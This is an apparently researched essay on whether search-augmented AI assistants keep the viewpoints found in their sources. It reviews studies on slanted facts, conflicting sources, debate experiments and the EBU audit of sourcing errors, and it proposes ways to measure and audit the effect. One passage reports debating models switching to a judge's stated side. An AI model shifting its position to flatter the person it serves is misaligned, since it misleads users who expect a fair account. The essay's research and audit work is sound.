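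The researchers studied *informational bias*, slant created by the choice of facts. An article can mislead through what it includes, emphasises or leaves out, even if every sentence is true. To find slanted facts, they had GPT-4o mini answer each question three times, using one article each time, and had another model break the answers into single statements. They counted statements that appeared on more than one side as shared. Software then labelled each remaining statement slanted or neutral, based on whether it could sway a reader. About 5,200 of the 71,400 statements were slanted.

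These labels are approximate. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which statements were slanted, and the software matched their majority view about as well as a single annotator did.

Each tested model then read all three articles and wrote one answer, which the researchers scored in three ways:

- *Coverage* is the share of the shared and neutral facts that appear in the answer.
- The *bias ratio* is the number of slanted facts in the answer divided by all the facts in it.
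- *Selective bias* is the share of one side's slanted facts that the answer repeats. Each side has its own score.

Suppose three articles about a proposed AI law contain 20 shared or neutral facts, plus four slanted facts from the left, two from the centre and four from the right. The table compares two invented answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the answer | 16 | 8 |
| Shared or neutral facts repeated | 11 | 6 |
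| Slanted facts repeated: left / centre / right | 2 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Coverage | 55% | 30% |
| Bias ratio | 31% | 25% |
| Selective bias: left / centre / right | 50% / 50% / 50% | 50% / 0% / 0% |

Answer 2 has the lower bias ratio, although it is the one-sided answer. Lai and colleagues treat lower scores for selective bias as better, but for someone who wants missing viewpoints back, equal scores across the three matter more than low ones. One side may consider a slanted fact important, so an answer that repeats no slanted facts may have lost the viewpoints along with the slant.

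### Which side's facts survive

The table shows the results for the five models that Lai and colleagues tested on all the questions.

| Model | Coverage | Bias ratio | Left's slanted facts repeated | Centre's | Right's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
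| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |

The evidence that fuller answers contain more slant is weak. GPT-4o mini had the highest coverage and the highest bias ratio, and Llama 2 had the lowest of both. But GPT-4o mini wrote the reference answers that the facts came from, which probably raises its coverage, and the researchers leave it out of their rankings for that reason. Among the other four models, Qwen2 had the highest coverage but a lower bias ratio than DeepSeek or TxGemma.

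The trade-off therefore depends heavily on Llama 2. Lai and colleagues attribute its low bias ratio to answers with fewer facts. But on a subset of 500 questions, its answers averaged 125 words, compared with 94 for Qwen2, and the models gave similar numbers of facts per word. More likely, Llama 2 wrote more text that matched none of the listed facts, which diluted the slanted ones. It still repeated more than half of each side's slanted facts.

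The paper also concludes that models consistently repeat more of the right's slanted facts than the centre's. All four ranked models showed this gap, which ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but every model's 95% confidence interval includes zero. Llama 2 had the largest gap, with an interval from −1.3 to +7.5 points.

The scores are noisy because an article contributed, on average, only 0.9 slanted facts per question. If a side has one slanted fact, its score for that question is either 0% or 100%. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions, DeepSeek's gap changed from +11.0 points to −10.1 in one run and −6.1 in another.

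Four small gaps in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they look, because all four models were given the same articles in the same order, with the centre article always in the middle. If models give less weight to the middle of a prompt, that alone could produce the gap. Several newer models repeated more of the slanted facts from the centre article than from either of the other two.

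The effect of model size is somewhat clearer. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 repeated more slanted facts from all three sides than the 7-billion version, by 7.9 points for the left, 12.5 for the centre and 5.8 for the right. Between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, the increases were 5.1, 3.1 and 8.2 points. Each score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but all six are in the same direction. Coverage hardly changed with size.

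The larger models also wrote longer answers, which left more room for each side's facts. That could help answers keep their sources' viewpoints if every side benefited equally. The largest model in the experiment is much smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, so the trend may not continue at that size.

A real search returns more than three pages. When the researchers added one extra passage from the web, the share of each side's slanted facts that the two tested models repeated fell by 1.1 to 6.4 points. Each additional page leaves less room in the answer for the others, so the answer could easily omit a viewpoint found on only one page.

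### Less slant, but also less information

Lai and colleagues tried to reduce the slant in Llama 2 and Qwen2. In one prompt they asked for neutrality, and in another they explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance. For Qwen2, these prompts cut the bias ratio from 10.0% to about 7%, but coverage fell from 54.0% to between 43% and 45%. Both effects were smaller for Llama 2.

The strongest remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trained the models on pairs of answers to prefer the one with fewer slanted facts. It lowered the bias ratio to 2.6% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Qwen2. But coverage also fell, by 21.9 points for Llama 2 and 33.4 for Qwen2, and both models' answers then included less than a quarter of the shared and neutral facts.

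The training method helps explain this. A model can avoid slanted facts by telling them apart from neutral ones, or by giving fewer facts of any kind. The second way is easier, and the training pairs did not reward keeping neutral facts. A developer who wants balanced answers would need to reward coverage as well.

The reported scores for selective bias rose on all three sides for both models, which is puzzling because an answer that is shorter and has a smaller share of slanted facts should repeat fewer of them. This could happen if the trained models often gave empty answers that counted in the averages for coverage and bias ratio but not for selective bias. The paper doesn't say whether they did. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these scores are poor evidence about which side the training helped or hurt.

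### When the pages argue with each other

The AllSides articles report the same event with different emphasis, whereas pages about whether to slow down AI openly contradict one another. A model has to identify that dispute before describing it.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues tested this in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), using 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Trained annotators read the results and recorded why they differed. Some contained outdated facts, while others gave compatible answers about different things. For 115 questions, the sources held conflicting opinions or reported conflicting research, such as on whether fasting is good for people with diabetes. The researchers decided that a good answer to these questions should state the disagreement and summarise the different views neutrally.

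With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to only 36.2% of the questions with conflicting opinions, compared with 74% to 83% for the other types of question. The researchers examined a sample of the failures and found answers that gave a single viewpoint and answers that mentioned several but strongly favoured one. A language model scored the answers, and it agreed with human judgements in 89% of the cases the researchers checked.

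Across all types of question, the search results supported 96.2% of the same model's factual sentences. An answer can therefore be well supported by its sources and still leave out one side of a debate.

Gemini could describe the disagreement when it had help. Its success rate on conflicting opinions rose from 36.2% to 73.3% when it had to classify the conflict before writing the answer, and to 87.9% when the researchers told it the right category. The two-step method made Gemini slightly worse on questions where the sources agreed (from 78.4% to 74.7%).

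The two-step method depends on the model recognising that a question is contested. The best model in the experiment chose the right category only 65.3% of the time. If a model's training text presented the benefits of AI as settled, the model might classify critical pages as outdated or mistaken rather than as one side of a debate, though Cattan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Reading the pages one at a time

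Models neglect sources even when the prompt asks them to be thorough. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 473 questions, such as whether law school is worth it, with about ten documents for each. The prompt told the model to use as many documents as possible and to cite them. When GPT-4 read all the documents in one prompt, it cited only 52% to 67% of them, depending on the question set and summary length. Its citations were accurate 95% to 97% of the time.

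To measure balance, the researchers labelled each document "yes" or "no" and compared the cited documents with an even split. If *p* is the share of cited documents on the "yes" side, the distance from an even split is

*D* = *p* log(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) / 0.5).

*D* is 0 for an even split. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.07 for a 68–32 split and 0.19 for an 80–20 split. GPT-4's three-paragraph summaries of questions from a debate website averaged 0.21.

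The researchers then built a system that handles each document separately. It first plans the summary's topics, chooses the relevant documents for each topic and writes a question suited to each document. The model answers each question using only the document it was written for, and lists that document's points for "yes" and "no". The system then writes the summary from this outline. On the same debate questions, it cited 87% of the documents, and its average distance from an even split fell to 0.07.

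Reading the documents separately seems to be the most important part of the system. When the researchers put the documents back into one prompt and kept everything else the same, the outline under each topic included 46% of the documents, down from 78%. In a test with 76 people, readers rated the system's summaries as more balanced than GPT-4's ordinary ones (4.03 versus 3.55 out of 5) and about as easy to read.

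Yang and colleagues got most of their improvement on disputed topics by balancing the documents that a model reads. The experiment with GPT-4 suggests that this isn't always enough, because a model that reads balanced documents together may still ignore some of them. However, a citation is a crude measure of whether an answer keeps a source's viewpoint. A model could cite a critic of AI only for the date of a conference, and the critic's document would still count as covered.

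Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model might ignore a document because of its position in the prompt or because it contradicts what the model learned in training. The second reason would support the steering claim, but their experiment didn't separate the two.

### Does a model argue badly for views it rejects?

An answer can mention every side and still make a poor case for some of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it again when they repeated and reworded the question. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, including whether artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is a threat to humanity. They kept the 145 that each of the four models answered consistently. Most of these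 were moral dilemmas.

The models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated one another in three rounds. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each debate and decided which side was right. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Each model had one rating for debates in which it argued for its own belief and another for debates in which it argued against it. A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their belief.

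The judge usually picked the same side of a question no matter which model defended it, so this result may not show that a model writes a weaker case for a view it rejects. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the side Haiku chose more often on a question won an average of 84.5% of its decisions, where the lowest possible figure is 50%.

One of the dilemmas is whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go. Suppose Haiku and every debater believe the answer is no. Each debater will tend to win when it argues for its belief and lose when it argues against it, even if its arguments are equally good both times. Having the models swap sides makes the contest fair between debaters, but it doesn't make the two sides equally easy to defend. The researchers didn't measure Haiku's own beliefs, so they can't tell whether debaters do better when defending their beliefs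 because Haiku shares those beliefs or because their arguments are better.

A second comparison suggests the opposite. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question. Without knowing which side the model believed, GPT-5 more often judged the argument against the model's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. Haiku decided which side was right, so its own view could determine the verdict. GPT-5 rated the writing and evidence, and a debater with the less popular side may need more examples to defend it. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that arguing against one's own belief leads to more elaborate text, as lying sometimes does in people. Both judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show which arguments would persuade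 a human reader.

Models can therefore write a competent case for a view they reject, at least when prompted to win a debate. An assistant answering a question about AI policy usually has no such instruction and chooses how much space to give each side, a choice the debates didn't test.

When the models could choose a side and the prompt described a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. An assistant that knows a user's opinion of AI might similarly make a stronger case for that opinion, whatever its own learned slant.

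### Do the cited pages support the answer?

The experiments on conflicting sources found that about 96% of sentences or citations had proper support, but audits of commercial assistants have found many more problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one such audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025.

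The journalists found a significant problem with sources in 31% of the answers. Some cited pages didn't contain the claim, some links were broken, and some answers gave no links at all. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited a Swiss report that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

The average combines results that varied widely between assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. The test may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to Radio France" without linking to anything from Radio France.

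The audit and the experiments also count errors differently. The experiments measure the share of sentences or citations with support, while the audit measures the share of answers with a significant problem. If each sentence has a 96% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, about 34% of ten-sentence answers (1 − 0.96¹⁰) would contain at least one unsupported sentence. Not every such error would be significant, but many answers can be flawed even when most sentences are supported.

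The audit is about a year and a half old, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its first study. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the report asks for more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

Context is the category most relevant to lost viewpoints. In this category, the journalists judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough information and the relevant perspectives. They found significant problems in 14% of answers overall and in 23% of Copilot's, which were the shortest. The category covers both missing facts and missing opinions, so fewer than 14% of answers may have lost a viewpoint.

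In one answer, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports between two people with opposing views, but gave only one person's view. Another answer used correct numbers in a misleading way. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

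None of the examples concerns AI policy, but one is about the AI chip company Nvidia. When the German broadcaster DW asked Gemini what Nvidia is famous for, half of the sources Gemini gave were from Nvidia itself. DW's journalists thought the answer read like a press release. An assistant that took most of its material on AI safety from AI companies could have the same problem, even if it reported every page correctly.

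### What readers can't find by opening the links

Most readers probably don't check answers against their sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, and it doesn't measure how many links a person opens or whether they compare the page with the answer.

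A full check of a single answer took some of the journalists in the EBU audit several hours. Long lists of links make the work harder and can make an answer look better researched than it is. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

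Even a patient reader who opens every link can miss an omitted viewpoint. If the model leaves an argument out, there is no sentence to check and no link to open. Citation accuracy is

number of supported sentences / number of sentences with factual claims,

and an argument that the model never mentioned is in neither number.

Suppose a search on the slowdown question returns five pages for a slowdown and five against. The assistant writes ten sentences, all from the pages against, and cites each one correctly. Its citation accuracy is 100%, but the answer contains nothing from the pages that support a slowdown. A reader who checks the links will find that they support every claim, and may become more confident that the answer is complete.

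Whether a reader can discover the omission depends on where the missing argument is. If it is in a cited article, as with the radio debate, a reader will find it by reading the whole article but may miss it by reading only the short passage attached to the citation. If it is on a page that the assistant read but didn't cite, the reader needs the full list of pages the assistant consulted. If the search never returned the argument, that list won't help, and only a reader who already knows the argument will notice that it is missing.

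## How could the effect of search on AI answers be measured directly?

Researchers could measure the effect directly by taking models that differ only in their training text about AI, asking them the same questions with and without search, and counting the viewpoints in their answers. No published study appears to have done this, although most of the parts needed for such a test exist.

Three studies come close to measuring this effect directly. Tice and colleagues trained suitable models but tested them without search. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with and without a supplied text, but on scientific facts rather than disputes. OpenAI further trained a model about the size of o4-mini on documents from Tice and colleagues, then ran chat and agent tests, none of which involved researching a debate about AI.

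### Three models and four conditions

The models that Tice and colleagues released would supply half of the design: the filtered model, the unfiltered one, and the one upsampled with documents about well-behaved AI. Each would answer the same contested questions, such as whether governments should slow down AI development, in four conditions:

- *Closed-book*: the model gets no documents.
- *Supplied pool*: the prompt contains every document in a fixed candidate pool, which covers all the viewpoints equally.
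- *Pool search*: the model searches the same pool and chooses what to open.
- *Live web*: the model searches the web instead.

The score is the number of viewpoints that the answer states fairly, out of a list agreed before the test.

The fixed pool matters because a live search engine changes from day to day and doesn't show what it left out. For this reason, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built a pool of 100,195 documents to test how well models research difficult factual questions. Using the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a search tool that matches words and 70.1% with one that matches meanings. Someone comparing two assistants with different search tools could therefore easily mistake a difference between the tools for one between the models.

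A test of slant would need to build its pool differently, however. They used OpenAI's o3 to find supporting pages, which people then checked, and GPT-4o to write the queries that found distracting ones. A pool built from one model's queries could reflect that model's slant. People who hold each view could choose the documents instead.

A model searching the live web may also find the test's answers. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models (2025)* tested how well models could predict benchmark results from descriptions of the experiments. An audit found that GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so the researchers switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. A test of viewpoints would have to exclude any page that reproduces its list.

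### The restored share

The main result would be the *restored share*, the part of the filtered model's loss that search makes up:

restored share = (*F*ₛ − *F*₀) / (*U*₀ − *F*₀)

*F*₀ and *U*₀ are the closed-book scores of the filtered and unfiltered models, and *F*ₛ is the filtered model's score with search or supplied documents. This table uses only invented numbers, for a question with 12 viewpoints on the list.

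| Condition | Filtered | Unfiltered | Upsampled | Restored share, filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 3 | 8 | 7 | – |
| Supplied pool | 10 | 11 | 11 | 140% |
| Pool search | 6 | 10 | 9 | 60% |
| Live web | 5 | 9 | 8 | 40% |

In the pool search, the filtered model gives six viewpoints, up from three without search. The unfiltered model gives eight without search, so the restored share is (6 − 3) / (8 − 3), or 60%. The share can exceed 100% because the unfiltered model also omits some viewpoints.

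Comparing the rows shows where viewpoints go missing. With all the documents in its prompt, the filtered model does almost as well as the unfiltered one, so it can evidently understand the missing arguments and write them down. When the models have to find the documents themselves, the filtered model loses four viewpoints and the unfiltered model loses one, so the problem in this example is the filtered model's searching. Each model loses one more viewpoint on the live web, which suggests a gap on the web or in the search engine's ranking rather than an effect of training.

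If the filtered model stated only four viewpoints even when given every document, it would be losing the others either in reading the documents or in writing the answer. Researchers could tell which by giving it one document at a time and asking for the main argument. If the model can state the argument but leaves it out of its full answer, the problem is in the writing.

Logs of the pool search would narrow down the cause further. Suppose the filtered model's searches return documents for eight of the 12 viewpoints, it opens documents for seven, and it states six, while the unfiltered model's figures are 12, 11 and 10. Both models lose one viewpoint when choosing what to open and another when writing, so the four-viewpoint difference between their answers comes from the queries.

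### What the restored share can hide

Although the restored share was 60%, the gap between the models narrowed by only 20%, from five viewpoints to four, because the unfiltered model also gained from searching the pool. Researchers would also need to report the remaining gap, which is the test of the steering claim.

The share also becomes unstable when training has removed few viewpoints. For the upsampled model in the table, a gain of two viewpoints would give a share of (9 − 7) / (8 − 7), or 200%. If filtering removed no viewpoints, the denominator would be zero. The closed-book comparison is therefore worth running first, because it would settle whether filtering removes viewpoints and needs no search tool.

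Another weakness is that a total doesn't show which viewpoints came back. With search, the filtered model might gain three viewpoints that the unfiltered model never mentioned and still lack all five that filtering removed. Researchers could also count how many of those five return. They should count arguments newer than the training text separately, because search adds these for the first time.

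A model might also score low for reasons other than missing arguments. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer questions in the test's format. They gave the models practice with the format, and the filtered model still did much worse than the unfiltered one. A test of viewpoints could check for other causes by including disputes unrelated to AI, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. If the filtered model also named fewer viewpoints on those, filtering probably made it worse at describing debates in general.

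### Who draws up the list of viewpoints?

The result depends heavily on which positions are listed. Nearly every answer will get full marks if the list contains only "for a slowdown" and "against a slowdown", but a short answer can't score well against a list of 40 variations.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let members of the public define the viewpoints. They recruited 1,208 people in the US, who each answered three of 60 questions about politics, values and personal life. Participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by others, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

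This is a good test of whether an answer states a view fairly, because the people who hold the view judge it. On gun control, the method found six viewpoints. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If the score weighted each viewpoint by how many people held it, the same answer could get 0.66, because one of the two was the majority view. The unweighted score is more useful for detecting missing viewpoints, because the weighted score barely changes when a rare view disappears.

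Without any filtering, the models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, and all eight models combined reached 0.69 at best. The unfiltered model in a search test would probably also start well below full coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that, on 15 political questions, models with better coverage tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more slanted. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and rests on seven models, but it is a reason not to substitute a neutrality score for counting viewpoints.

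A list of AI policy arguments drawn from a public sample will omit any that nobody in the sample knows, which might include the argument that current safety tests can't detect a deceptive model. Public comments on proposed regulations, which *DOCKET* (2026) compares with model output, would probably include more specialist arguments, but also more from organised interests. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks free-form crowd responses into separate claims. It found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief, so the test questions shouldn't reveal any.

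It would probably be sensible to use lists from the public, from campaigners on each side and from researchers, and to publish the score for each list. Using a language model to merge or shorten the lists would be risky, because a model with a slant on AI could merge a critic's argument into a milder one. *DOCKET* uses a model to compress about 78 ways of framing an issue into about 25.

Counting viewpoints alone would reward a model that pads its answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with *validity*:

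validity = listed viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

An answer with six of the 12 viewpoints on the list and four that are not on it has a coverage of 50% and a validity of 60%. Low validity could mean that the model invented positions or that the list missed real ones, so people would have to read the extra four.

Scoring thousands of answers by hand would be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings, and its ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with theirs. But an automated judge would have its own learned view of AI. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking such judges against human ratings, particularly on perspectives less familiar to the judge, which are the ones this test covers.

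### The released models are poor searchers

Tice and colleagues say their models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, can't use tools or reason over long texts. A slightly larger model also searched badly in *CAFE* (2026), where an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 4.4% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions exactly right, and 7.7% after extra training. A free-search test on models of this size would measure lack of skill as well as slant. If neither model found anything, the gap between them would look small even if search could have changed their answers by different amounts.

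The supplied-pool condition is feasible with short documents. The models can read 16,384 tokens at once, which is enough for 12 documents of 700 words. The documents that Chen and colleagues collected average about 5,200 words, so two would nearly fill that space. Researchers could also simplify the search by having each model write five queries in plain text, using software to fetch the results, and showing the model one result at a time. The queries would still reveal whether a filtered model looks for different things.

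Teaching the small models to search is riskier, because the training could erase the difference under study. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships, and then on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The model could still discuss the charter about as well as before, so a model's knowledge of an argument may survive training better than its inclination to act on it. Researchers would still need to give all the models identical search training on unrelated subjects and then repeat the closed-book test.

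A larger upsampled model is feasible, since the same study added up to a billion tokens of documents to existing models with up to 110 billion parameters. A larger *filtered* model takes much more computing, because a developer can't easily remove the effect of text that a model has already been trained on. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip.

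talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers an odd alternative. One of its models, with 13 billion parameters, read only English text from before 1931, and another with the same design read modern text for comparison. The older one has read nothing about AI, or about computers and the internet. If it could summarise the case for an AI slowdown from supplied pages, a lack of background would be a weaker explanation for failures in the filtered model. If it couldn't, the reason might be any of the last 95 years.

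### Auditing what an assistant read

Nobody outside a company can retrain its assistant without the writing about AI, but an auditor could still ask whether the pages it read were typical of those available. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, propose a way to do this. (Xiao and Yu's experiment with invented worlds is a separate paper.)

The method starts with a candidate pool of *N* documents and gives each a score *Y* between −1 and +1. On the slowdown question, a page wholly in favour would score +1 and a page wholly against −1. The *candidate-pool average* is the mean score of all *N* documents, and the *Opened Mean* is the mean score of the pages the assistant opened. The two averages can differ greatly if the assistant followed up on its early results or stopped searching as soon as they agreed.

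An auditor who has scored every document can compare the two averages directly. The correction is for cases where only the scores of the opened pages are known. It uses a prediction *m* for each document, made before the search from information such as its title, and a record of how likely the search was to choose each page:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σₜ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* *p*ₜ *s*ₜ)

Here *m̄* is the average prediction for the whole pool, and *K* is the largest number of pages the search could open. For the page opened at step *t*, *p*ₜ is the probability of choosing that page and *s*ₜ is the probability that the search gets as far as step *t*. The estimate starts with the predictions and adjusts them by how wrong they were for the opened pages. Pages that the search was unlikely to open get more weight because they represent similar pages that it missed.

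In an invented example, the pool has ten pages, six for a slowdown and four against, so the candidate-pool average is (6 − 4) / 10 = +0.2. The search favours the opposing pages, each of which has a 3 in 20 chance of being opened next at every step, compared with 1 in 15 for each supporting page. The assistant always opens five pages, so every *s*ₜ is 1. The predictions are all 0.

A typical search opens three opposing pages and two supporting ones, for an Opened Mean of (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2. An auditor who looked only at those pages would conclude that the pool leans against a slowdown. In the correction, each supporting page has a weight of 1 / (10 × 1/15) = 1.5, and each opposing page has a weight of 1 / (10 × 3/20) ≈ 0.67. The estimate is

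(2 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.67) / 5 ≈ +0.2,

which matches the whole pool. If the search reached the fifth page only half the time, *s*₅ would be 0.5 and that page's weight would double.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and the search could have chosen any document. The predictions can be poor. But a single search can still be far off. If the assistant happened to open four opposing pages and one supporting page, the estimate would be about −0.23. The full method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), therefore moves the estimate part of the way back towards the predictions:

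CESS = *m̄* + *λ*(estimate − *m̄*),

limited to the range from −1 to +1. With *λ* at 0.5, the −0.23 becomes −0.12. The lucky +0.2 also shrinks, to +0.1, so CESS gives up some accuracy in good cases to avoid large errors in bad ones.

### How much the correction helps

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two open models searched for four rounds each, with the studies in different orders. In a second test, the researchers connected a public research agent, Open Deep Research, to a fixed set of documents on 36 debate claims. The table shows the average distance from the candidate-pool average, on the scale from −1 to +1.

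| Way of estimating the pool average | Error, medical reviews | Error, public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Correction without *λ* | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% with the public agent. Whether supporting or opposing documents came first in the search results also affected CESS less, by 39.4% and 87.2% respectively.

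The record of what the agent did contributed little to the 60.1% reduction in error, since the predictions alone, which ignore the search, reduced it by 58%. The public-agent figures also cover only the first two documents opened in each search, when an average of opened pages is least reliable. On the medical questions, the correction without *λ* was worse than no correction, though combining it with the predictions was better than both.

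A simpler method sometimes had lower error than CESS. In a longer test on the same kind of debate claims, moving the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the average from other questions gave an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS. Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with a simple method of this kind in 28 settings. When the two had equal error, CESS was less sensitive to document order in ten settings, and there was no detectable difference in the other 18. When they were equally sensitive to order, CESS had lower error in three settings and higher error in ten.

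The method is also hard to apply to a commercial assistant. In the experiments, software drew each document at random and recorded the probabilities it used. An outside auditor would have to estimate those probabilities. Estimating them worked well in a simulation, where the error was 0.057 with estimated probabilities and 0.058 with exact ones, but the simulated search chose documents by features that were available to the estimator.

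An average also can't replace the list of viewpoints, because an average of zero could come from five strong arguments on each side or from ten pages that take no side. A press release that appears in the pool six times counts six times unless the auditor reduces its weight, which the method allows.

### Pages the search could never reach

The correction fails if the assistant had no chance of opening some of the documents, perhaps because a publisher blocks its crawler. No weighting of the opened pages can stand in for those. Xiao and colleagues then report a range. If *ρ* is the share of the pool that the search can't reach and *θ*₊ is the average score of the rest, the candidate-pool average lies between

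(1 − *ρ*)*θ*₊ − *ρ* and (1 − *ρ*)*θ*₊ + *ρ*.

Suppose the assistant can reach eight of ten pages, six for a slowdown and two against. Then *θ*₊ is +0.5 and *ρ* is 0.2, so the pool average lies between +0.2, if both blocked pages oppose a slowdown, and +0.6, if both support it. The pool leans towards a slowdown across this whole range.

The range is always 2*ρ* wide, so it soon becomes useless as the search can reach fewer pages. In one simulation, the search followed a fixed rule and could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but it was about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide. Real search engines may be closer to this case than to the random draws in the main experiments, because the same query often returns the same first page of results.

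### Why a good correction can't measure steering

Xiao and colleagues prove that the effect of training on search can't be measured by running CESS on the filtered and unfiltered models and comparing the two estimates. If a method's estimate equals the candidate-pool average in expectation for every way of searching, then any two ways of searching the same pool have the same expected estimate, and the expected difference is zero.

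Suppose the filtered model's Opened Mean in the ten-page pool is −0.2 and the unfiltered model's is +0.4. A perfect correction moves both to +0.2. This shows the auditor which way the pool leans, but it removes the 0.6 difference in what the two models read, and the steering claim is about that difference.

To measure the effect of search directly, researchers must change one part of the search and hold the rest fixed. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs on medical questions. They varied whether the agent chose the documents or software picked them at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or always continued for ten rounds. The effect of the agent's document choices was fairly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effect of its stopping decisions was not (0.10), so a test of whether a slanted model stops too early would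 need many more repetitions. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of document choice, at 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other.

Researchers could run a similar intervention on the filtered and unfiltered models. They would let both search the pool, save the pages each one opened, and then have each model write a second answer from the other's pages. If the filtered model includes the missing viewpoints when it uses the unfiltered model's pages, the omission came from its own search. If it still leaves them out, the omission comes from how it reads the pages or writes the answer.
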